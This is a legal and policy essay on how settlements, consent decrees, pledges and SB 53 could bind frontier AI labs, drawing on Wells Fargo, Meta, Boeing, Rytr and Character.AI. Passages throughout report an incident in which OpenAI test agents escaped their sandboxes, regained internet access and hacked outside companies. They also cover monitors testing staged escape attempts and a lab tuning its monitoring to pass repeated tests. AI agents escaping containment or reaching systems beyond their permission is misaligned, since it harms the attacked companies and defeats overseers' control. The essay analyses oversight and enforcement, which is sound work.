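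The asset cap on Wells Fargo punished bad management, not a broken settlement, but it is still the best test of limiting a company's business as a sanction because it lasted until June 2025. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's did not grow. A bank like Wells Fargo earns roughly 1% a year on its assets. If the cap kept it from adding $500 billion in assets, it would have lost around $5 billion in profit each year, as much as Facebook's entire penalty.

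The cap also avoided most of the difficulty with p, because the Fed did not have to catch the bank in a new violation and prove it. The cap stayed in place until Wells Fargo could show that it had reformed, so the bank lost money by delaying, at no cost to the Fed.

The Fed's asset cap did not fix Wells Fargo quickly. The bank paid $1 billion in April 2018 over car insurance and mortgages, $250 million in 2021 partly for failing to carry out a 2018 order, and $3.7 billion in 2022 over various abuses of customers. Some of that conduct predated the cap. There is also no way to observe what the bank would have done without the cap, so nobody can say how much of the eventual reform it caused. Limits on a business can also hurt its customers. The Fed had to relax the cap in 2020 so that the bank could lend more to small companies during the pandemic.

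An equivalent for an AI developer might be a ban on testing hacking agents with their safeguards reduced, or on training runs above a certain size, until the monitor certified that the sandboxes were sound. Such a ban would hurt a lab far more than the Fed's restriction hurt the bank, because a frontier lab that stopped advancing for even a year would probably lose its place. The threat would therefore be powerful, but carrying it out might give the lead to a less careful rival. The Fed also already had examiners inside the bank and broad legal powers over it, whereas an attorney general would need the lab's consent or a judge's order.

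### Who can bring a breach to court

Only the governments that joined the Meta judgment and the courts that entered it can enforce it. Private parties get no new right to sue over a breach, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). If a 14-year-old in Ohio gets past the two-hour limit every night, the parents can write to their attorney general but cannot sue Meta for breaking the judgment.

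The judgment also states that it sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. A family in Florida, which did not join, would therefore struggle to argue that Meta was careless simply because it lacked a limit it had promised to other states.

There are decent reasons to let only attorneys general enforce a decree. Otherwise, thousands of plaintiffs could ask different courts to interpret the same clause, and few companies would sign. An attorney general can also forgive a trivial breach if the company fixes it quickly, which private lawyers working for a share of the damages have less reason to do. But an attorney general may lose interest, as with any decree. Meta faces 51 governments, so one indifferent official matters less, although each may assume that another is watching. A decree between OpenAI and California alone would have a single enforcer.

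The Boeing case shows that victims' rights can be of little help when victims have no power to enforce the agreement. O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the families were crime victims under federal law, and in 2023 that the department had broken that law by not consulting them before it signed the 2021 agreement, but he gave them no remedy. When they appealed, the Fifth Circuit called their challenge premature. They tried again after the criminal case was dismissed, and in March 2026 the court held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement.

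The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that judges had told them they were too early and then too late. That complaint is hard to disagree with, even if each ruling was defensible by itself. The court also held that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The Department of Justice's public case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, shows that the court refused a rehearing in May 2026 and closed the matter in June.

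One compromise would borrow from the Clean Water Act, which lets a citizen sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A settlement with an AI developer could name a few outsiders, such as the companies its agents had attacked, and let them go to the judge if the attorney general had not acted on a complaint within 60 days. OpenAI would resist this, but letting a few named companies enforce the settlement would be much less risky for it than letting any member of the public do so.

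### Why governments hesitate to punish

Prosecutors usually explain their restraint by saying that a conviction could hurt innocent people, and they cite Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it was indicted. Even a company that survives a conviction can lose licenses or government contracts. Boeing, for example, employs around 170,000 people and is one of the world's two large airliner makers.

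Critics think that big companies escape punishment because governments depend on them or fear them. Their favorite example is the Justice Department's treatment of HSBC in 2012. Staff of a House committee reported in 2016 that Attorney General Eric Holder had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute the bank. Holder told senators in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so might damage the economy. But he later insisted that no bank was too big to jail.

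These explanations are hard to separate, since the companies with the largest number of innocent employees are also the most powerful. But they lead to different predictions about sanctions that hurt only the company and its managers. A prosecutor who was worried only about factory workers would still insist on a strict monitor and pursue executives. In Boeing's case, the government gave up the monitor, although keeping it would not have hurt factory workers, and the only person it prosecuted was a technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted. Concern for the innocent can explain why Boeing avoided a conviction, but not why the government accepted a consultant in place of a monitor.

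Evidence that convicted public companies seldom collapse also weakens the case for restraint by prosecutors. But it may not apply to AI labs, which depend on investors' confidence and on staff who could leave for a rival within a week. A lab that lost a tenth of its researchers after a conviction could fall behind permanently, and its lawyers would surely tell prosecutors that.

Governments will find other reasons to spare a leading lab. Federal agencies use its models, and many officials see American labs as an asset in the competition with China. These concerns would matter less to a state attorney general than to the Pentagon's lawyers, but OpenAI is a large San Francisco employer, and its founders and investors pay California taxes.

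A state that signs a settlement in 2027 should assume that whoever holds the office in 2030 may not want to fight the company over a breach. The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo was useful here because it stayed in place until the bank persuaded officials to lift it. Boeing's punishment depended on prosecutors choosing to act, and in the end they chose not to.

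## How obligations are changed, ended early or lost

A company can escape a settlement without breaking it. The government can drop the case, a judge can loosen the terms, or the company can change hands. A duty can also stay in force long after changes in technology have made it pointless. The company pays no penalty in any of these cases, and most get less attention than a breach would.

### A new administration changes its mind

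Rytr is a small company whose software writes emails, advertisements and other text for subscribers. It used to offer a tool that turned a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, often with specifics the user had never supplied. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive shoppers, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy.

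Rytr settled without admitting liability. The FTC's order, which became final on 16 December 2024, banned the company from offering any service dedicated to, or advertised for, writing reviews or testimonials. It also imposed the usual duties to keep records and report on compliance, as JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* notes. The commission set the order aside on 22 December 2025, so it lasted 371 days instead of the usual 20 years.

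According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the 2024 complaint against Rytr did not describe a violation of the law. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies the deceptive material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The commissioners found none of these in Rytr's case, partly because the complaint did not identify any false review that anyone had used. They also thought a tool for drafting reviews had honest uses and the ban burdened innovation in AI.

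Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had dissented on similar grounds in 2024. Ferguson wrote that the FTC's theory would also condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers". By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and no Democrats were left to dissent. Only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast (2025).

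Ferguson's legal argument is respectable, although Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, can invent details about a product its user never bought. The procedure is more worrying. The FTC relied on its broad discretion to decide what the public interest requires, without claiming that the facts had changed. It also relied on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House directed it to review all its orders and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy reported that Rytr's was the first order to fall under that instruction. The FTC normally has to give a company notice and 30 days to answer before it reopens an order, but Rytr consented, and the shoppers the order was supposed to protect had no right to object.

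The reversal was easier because Rytr had admitted nothing and no court had ruled, so the commissioners could call the original case a mistake without contradicting any finding. An order that came with a signed statement of facts would have been more awkward to disown. A later commission could set aside an FTC order on OpenAI's testing just as easily.

The Justice Department's policy on corporate monitors has changed repeatedly in recent years. In 2018 its Criminal Division encouraged prosecutors to appoint a monitor only where there was a "demonstrable need", according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). From 2021 the Biden administration dropped the suggestion that monitors should be the exception. In May 2025 the division moved back toward limiting their use. Its new policy capped monitors' rates and criticized "unrestrained monitors",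 and the department confirmed that it was reviewing every existing corporate agreement and monitorship to decide whether to end it early, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Six months later, the department had ended some monitorships early and kept others, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025). Monitoring of Glencore, a commodities trader that had pleaded guilty to bribery and price manipulation in 2022, had already ended ahead of schedule earlier in 2025. Ending a monitorship early can make sense if the company has already fixed its problems. But the best evidence suggests that violations fall mainly while a monitor is there, so the public probably loses part of what it bargained for when one leaves early.

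Benesch, another law firm, expects prosecutors applying the 2025 policy to disfavor monitors for highly regulated companies, for crimes that do not involve national interests, and for companies that voluntarily hire outside compliance consultants. An AI lab would not be an obvious candidate for this leniency, because few regulators supervise AI labs closely and hacking by their agents clearly involves national interests. A lab could still improve its chances by hiring a consultant, which any lab could easily afford.

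This kind of reversal is a routine risk. If prosecutors are equally likely to sign a three-year agreement at any point in a president's four-year term, three-quarters of these agreements will run into the next term. A 20-year FTC order lasts as long as five terms.

### A court loosens the terms

The government cannot release a company from a duty in a consent decree unless a judge agrees. Federal courts decide these requests using the test from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*.

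In 1979 Suffolk County, Massachusetts, signed a decree promising to build a new jail in Boston with one detainee per cell. The number of detainees then grew much faster than the county had expected. In 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The judge refused, applying a strict rule from 1932 that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong". In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court replaced that rule with a more flexible test in two steps:

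1. The side that wants the change must show a significant change in the facts or the law. New facts count if they make compliance substantially more onerous, make the decree unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or make enforcing it harmful to the public. They ordinarily do not count if that side anticipated them when it signed.
2. The new terms must be suitably tailored to the change. A judge should not use the occasion to cut the decree down to the minimum that the law requires.

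Suppose a lab promises in a decree that an engineer will read the full log of every test agent, which takes ten minutes per log. The lab runs 1,000 test agents a month when it signs, so one engineer can read them all. Two years later it runs 500,000 a month and would need more than 500 engineers. Compliance has become more onerous, but the state would reply that everybody in 2026 expected the number of agents to grow, and it might well win. Even so, the public would gain little from making 500 engineers skim logs. A properly tailored change would let software read every log while engineers read whatever it flagged and a random sample of the rest. A state could avoid much of the argument by writing the expected growth into the decree, so that the lab could not later call it a surprise.

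The case for flexibility is strong where technology changes fast. Engineers who have to follow one absurd rule will probably take the others less seriously, and a company is more likely to accept a ten-year decree if it can get relief from terms that stop making sense. The Supreme Court also warned in *Horne v. Flores* (2009) that long decrees can tie elected officials to their predecessors' choices, but that argument has little force for a company, whose new managers inherit its debts and contracts anyway.

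A company and a friendly new administration might jointly ask the judge to end a decree, as Rytr and the FTC would presumably have done if their settlement had been one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, had accused Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage broker, of discouraging Black applicants, and Townstone settled in late 2024 for $105,000. In 2025 the agency's new leaders joined Townstone in asking the court to undo the judgment. Judge Franklin Valderrama refused, reasoning that parties must be able to rely on final judgments. One trial judge's ruling over a small sum does not prove much, but in Rytr's case the agency needed nobody's permission.

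A state judge asked to change a decree against OpenAI would probably apply California's rule, which lets a court change an injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if the change would serve "the ends of justice." That last ground gives a judge more discretion than *Rufo* does. Detailed findings about why each duty was necessary would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that justice no longer required that duty.

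### Whether state decrees last longer than federal ones

The Meta judgment runs for ten years, until August 2036. California will elect an attorney general in 2030 and again in 2034, so Bonta is unlikely to be enforcing it at the end. But 51 governments signed it, and a single new official cannot release Meta from its duties to the other 50. By contrast, a president can change the policy of every federal agency in a few months.

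The greater danger to a state decree is that Congress can pass a law overriding state rules. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to oppose the KIDS Act, a federal bill that would displace many state laws on online safety and AI chatbots. The California Attorney General's *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026) argues that federal law "should set a floor, not a ceiling". The White House also wants to displace state AI laws and issued an executive order for that purpose on 11 December 2025, as the law firm Alston & Bird describes. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute or a court's judgment, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws.

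Meta and the states each waived the right to challenge the judgment on the ground that a later federal law pre-empts it. Without the waiver, Meta could cite a weak federal statute as a significant change in the law under *Rufo* and ask to be released from the judgment. The waiver probably holds against an ordinary pre-emption argument, because courts usually treat pre-emption as a defense that a company can waive.

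However, the waiver binds only the parties. Congress can still change the law behind a court's continuing order, as the Supreme Court accepted in a dispute over a bridge in the 1850s, and a statute that expressly ended such judgments would be hard to challenge. A judge also could not order Meta to do something that federal law forbids. OpenAI's lawyers would probably resist signing a similar waiver, since the company wants industry-wide rules and might hope they would replace whatever it had promised California.

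No study appears to have compared how long state and federal settlements last. The 1998 tobacco settlement is the best example of a lasting state settlement, because it has survived 28 years of elections in 46 states. But it pays those states billions of dollars, which gives every new governor a reason to keep it. An order that only required a lab to seal its sandboxes would give governors no such financial reason.

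Some federal settlements have also lasted. The antitrust judgment against Microsoft, for example, began under President Bush and ended under President Obama. The form of a settlement may therefore matter more than which government signs it. State decrees probably last longer than FTC orders and prosecution agreements, which federal officials can end on their own, but it is not clear that they outlast federal decrees supervised by an independent judge.

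### The company is sold or fails

A settlement binds the company that signed it, so a company that later buys the business might claim that it never promised anything. The Meta judgment therefore has a successor clause, which extends Meta's duties to whoever succeeds it. This usually works in an ordinary merger, partly because courts can often hold a buyer to an existing order if it knew about the order and carried on the same business. Successor clauses are harder to enforce in bankruptcy.

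Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In January it had settled several suits from families who blamed its chatbots for their children's self-harm or suicide. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Such sales are meant to raise more money for the seller's creditors, since buyers pay more if they do not take on the seller's liabilities. Morgan Lewis (2026) calls them one of the most common tools in a restructuring.

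The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale of Character.AI users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the 48-page contract Character.AI offered to bidders contained none of them. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, with a bid of $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the proposed deal would not have required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections, and that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts.

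Character.AI also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly minors' chats, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards state law requires.

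Their objections seem to have worked in part. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, and no accounts or data of under-18s. Disney won a perpetual license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.ai scheduled the court hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December and expected to complete them around the end of the month.

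According to the announcement, the buyer is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. That commitment would be much stronger if the judge wrote it into the order approving the sale. In late 2025, for example, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. That was its own policy, so a new owner could reverse it wherever no law or order required it.

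The states had about six weeks to raise all of this, as objectors in a case they had not brought. If a consent decree had already been in place, they could have relied on that order, though it might not have survived. A buyer in a "free and clear" sale could argue that the sale removes duties specific to the old company. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a bankrupt man to discharge an order to clean up a waste site because, by then, the state was in effect seeking money from him. A duty simply to stop doing something dangerous should be more likely to survive, and buyers must obey the general law whatever the sale order provides.

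A frontier lab's most valuable asset is its trained models, which a buyer can copy onto its own computers in a day. If OpenAI's successor clause covered only a buyer of the whole company, a firm that bought one model in a bankruptcy could run hacking tests with it in any sandbox. The duties should follow the models as well as the company. The state should get notice of any sale early enough to object, and the buyer should have to sign the decree before it gets the files. A letter of credit from a bank would also help, because the money behind it normally stays outside the bankrupt company's estate.

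A lab that stays in business might still escape its duties by hiring a contractor to run the tests. Federal court orders bind a company's agents and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, as well as the company itself, so this would probably not work against a carefully worded decree. It might work against a contract that covered only "tests conducted by OpenAI".

### The technology moves on

A duty can survive elections, court rulings and the sale of the company and still become useless. This might have happened to Rytr's ban if the FTC had kept it. The order covered services dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose, but any general chatbot will now write a convincing review on request. Stopping one small company from selling a review-writing tool would have made shoppers in 2030 no safer.

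A drafter can write a duty in three ways, and each ages differently.

| How the duty is written | Example for an AI lab | Main strength | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named practice | No test agent may connect to the public internet | A judge can easily tell whether the lab broke it | Badly, once agents find a route that the rule does not mention |
| A measured result | The lab must catch at least 95% of the monitor's staged escape attempts | The lab can change its methods freely | Better, as long as someone keeps the tests new |
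| A process for updating the rules | The lab must revise its containment rules every three months and after every escape | It can cover dangers that nobody foresaw | Well on paper, but the revisions can become a formality |

OpenAI's agents showed how quickly a rule that names a specific practice can become outdated. An April 2026 rule banning agents from using email and chat programs would have been clear and easy to enforce, but it would not have covered the message board in the package store. Rules that name specific practices are still useful for dangers that will not change much. Keeping an agent off the internet will probably still matter in 2030, even if the methods change.

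Requiring measured results lets the lab's engineers choose the methods, which they understand better than a judge does. But the lab will learn to pass the test. If the monitor repeated the same 200 escape attempts every quarter, the lab could train its monitoring software to recognize them and still miss any others. Chance also affects the results. A lab that catches 95% of attempts on average would fall short of a target of 190 out of 200 about four times in ten, while one that catches only 93% would reach it about one time in six. Testing more attempts would reduce both errors, and the settlement could treat a narrow miss as a reason to test again before anyone pays a penalty.

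A duty to keep updating the rules is the only one of the three that can respond to something wholly new. But the lab usually writes the updates, and an outside assessor may approve them as readily as Facebook's first assessor approved its privacy program. A requirement such as "Review your safeguards regularly" is also too vague to enforce through contempt. The duty is firmer if the settlement sets a date for each revision, lets the monitor propose changes, and makes those changes binding unless the lab persuades the judge otherwise within 30 days.

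A serious settlement needs a few named practices for the permanent dangers, measured results for most of the others, and a process for replacing the tests. It also has to give the lab as much reason to care about results in the fourth year as in the first.

Governments usually lower a company's penalty at signing in return for reforms they hope will work. Jennings (2021), in *Follow-up Enforcement*, calls this the "clawback" approach, because the government's remedy if the reforms fail is to take the benefit back. One of his examples is the fashion company Ralph Lauren, which received a non-prosecution agreement over foreign bribery in 2013. The reforms listed in the agreement included translating the company's anticorruption policy into eight languages. The translation may well help, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped paying bribes.

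Clawbacks are rare because officials prefer new cases to policing old settlements, need internal approval to act, and often can revoke only the whole deal. Jennings would give credit only for results the company has demonstrated. The government and the company would first set objectives. The company would then find the root causes of its misconduct, design reforms, decide how to assess them, and keep adjusting. It would earn a lower penalty only after a final assessment.

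Suppose the proper penalty for an AI lab is $400 million and the state is willing to give up $300 million of it in exchange for safe testing. In the usual deal, the lab pays $100 million at signing, and the state has to go back to court for the rest if the lab's sandboxes still let models escape. Under follow-up enforcement, the lab would owe the full $400 million and could earn back up to $300 million after two years, perhaps all of it for catching 95% of staged escapes and half for catching 85%.

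This arrangement also protects the state if it later neglects the settlement. Such neglect usually benefits the company, but here the lab would have to press the attorney general to get its money, much as Wells Fargo had to persuade the Federal Reserve to lift the cap on its assets.

Under this proposal, some cases would not settle, because a company will pay less for a discount that it might not get. An official friendly to the company could also certify good results without checking them. To prevent that, the settlement could set the refund by a formula based on the monitor's test scores and require a judge to approve any departure from the formula.

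## Safety promises AI developers have already made to governments

A state gains little by settling for duties that a developer already owes. OpenAI signed a governance agreement with California in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies made a joint pledge at the White House. Three states have also passed safety laws for frontier developers. Most of these duties concern who makes safety decisions and what a company must publish, and very few concern how a lab runs its tests.

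### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended that control. State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave power over the plan to Bonta in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and to Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After both offices pressed it, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose.

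Bonta's office and OpenAI wrote down the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. The parts that matter most for safety are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
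- The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can demand precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors had to stay off it too.
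- The company has to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff have to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit has to give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own voting rights or a move out of California.

Jennings set nearly the same conditions in a separate Statement of No Objection.

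The memorandum does not mention test environments, require OpenAI to report an escape, or set any specific technical standard. Its closest provision is a promise to keep taking "measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which is probably too vague for a judge to enforce.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission is unusually strong as written, but it binds directors, who don't configure sandboxes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that on 27 June OpenAI's own responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents regained internet access almost two weeks later. The rule did not directly govern the responders' decision unless the question reached the board.

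A director who approved a risky test could argue that speed serves the mission because OpenAI serves humanity by staying ahead of less careful rivals. Someone can sincerely believe this, so to prove a breach, Bonta would have to show that the director was really thinking about money.

### What the attorneys general gave in return

Bonta promised only not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. He released no claims. The memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other lawsuit, and in it the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Bonta was therefore free to sue over the July attack, and his November complaint names both the company and the nonprofit as defendants.

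Either the attorney general or OpenAI can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing, which makes it harder to abandon than an FTC order. But a future attorney general and OpenAI could still end it without asking a judge, because no court entered it as an order.

The memorandum sets no fixed penalty for a breach and provides for no monitor. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. If he proved a breach, a judge could perhaps order OpenAI to comply, and he also has his ordinary powers over charities. Outsiders have much less chance of enforcing OpenAI's commitments. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier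 AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

The state also lost most of its leverage when the restructuring closed, much as it would after giving a release. It may soon regain some, because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier and would have to notify Bonta first if the sale weakened the nonprofit's voting rights.

Bonta sued for nuisance and unfair competition rather than breach of the memorandum, a reasonable choice, since nothing in the memorandum clearly forbade what happened in July. One paragraph might still have helped him, because in it OpenAI promised to give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. He now alleges that OpenAI withheld the details of more than 80 losses of control. The promise is loosely worded, but the state had it before sending any subpoenas.

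### The memorandum's first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general. It rated five as compliant and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it found no public sign of a breach. It called three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

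The coalition is not neutral, since three of the review's five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But the review gives OpenAI credit where there is evidence, and the eight presumptions fairly reflect how little an outsider can check. Nobody outside can confirm that the quarterly meetings happen or that the safety committee's right of approval is still in a contract.

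The committee seems to have used its power. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, had held up others by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. That is encouraging, though the public learned it from a trial, not from anything the memorandum required OpenAI to publish. It is still unclear which models Kolter meant, or whether anyone told the committee in May that test agents had reached the internet.

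Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes the nonprofit's committee the final authority on safety. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff work for it.

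On 9 September the nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second director with no seat on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October, calls this the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The appointment came six weeks before the deadline, which is not quite last-minute, and Christiano's expertise in safety makes it one of the memorandum's clearest successes. But the critics are right about the numbers, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

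The report card also faults OpenAI for closing four safety teams in about two years and for taking safety out of its mission. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared when OpenAI restructured. Neither step appears to break the memorandum, which requires no particular team and locks in the mission as already worded in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. A related complaint is that, about two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which chief executive Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders own shares. The memorandum requires a "robust" policy on conflicts of interest but does not require OpenAI to publish it.

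In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said he had secured concessions ensuring that safety "will be prioritized", but thirteen months later he accused OpenAI in court of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety and accountability". OpenAI has said that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation of the July attack. Its first annual report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain did its review.

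### A "morally binding" pledge

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. The plan has four points, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes in outline:

1. Each company will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned with human intentions.
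2. It will give its oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or getting into systems they should not touch.
3. Outside parties will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will review reports on how well the controls are working.

The second point directly addresses the July attack, and a company that took it seriously would be safer. But the White House announced no way to enforce any of the four points. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The agreement sets no deadline or penalty, and there is no contract for a judge to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

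A public promise can still have legal consequences, because a company that makes one and ignores it may be deceiving its customers. California's unfair competition claim against OpenAI rests partly on this argument. The FTC can bring similar cases. Although Trump had left it off his list of agencies that would deal with AI wrongdoing, on 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. A deception case needs a fairly specific promise, such as "We will let outside auditors inspect every sandbox each quarter", because a vague one like "we will have robust internal controls" could hardly be false.

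In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that four outside research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It also published rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is a real improvement on a two-day visit, and probably the most useful outside scrutiny any frontier lab now gets. No government is a party to the arrangement, so OpenAI could end it without owing any state an explanation.

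### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legislation tracker MultiState (2025). These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and may not mislead the public about whether they do. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days.

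Only the attorney general can seek fines under California's AI safety law, up to $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The original draft allowed $10 million for the worst events, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Neither amount would deter a lab that saved $200 million by running insecure sandboxes.

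Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can bring their own lawsuits. That could matter a lot, because insiders notice lapses long before a regulator does. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. It now mainly covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside those roles who noticed an open internet connection might not qualify.

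Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and gives the government ways to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point. This is a good argument for flexible rules, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence and on companies writing frameworks that place real requirements on themselves.

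### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had called it the first to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

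*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said that the wording of the framework was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for long autonomous tasks, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

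The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the caption of Bonta's November complaint does not cite SB 53. So no court has settled who was right. OpenAI's reading may be honest, but the dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must obey, because they can also explain afterwards what the rules meant. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule.

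A company can also write itself a less demanding framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys outside the company. It also says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework promised to work with them on testing. The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but OpenAI now probably risks a fine only for violating the newer framework, which largely doesn't cover internal tests like the one that led to the July attack.

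### Why California was not owed a report

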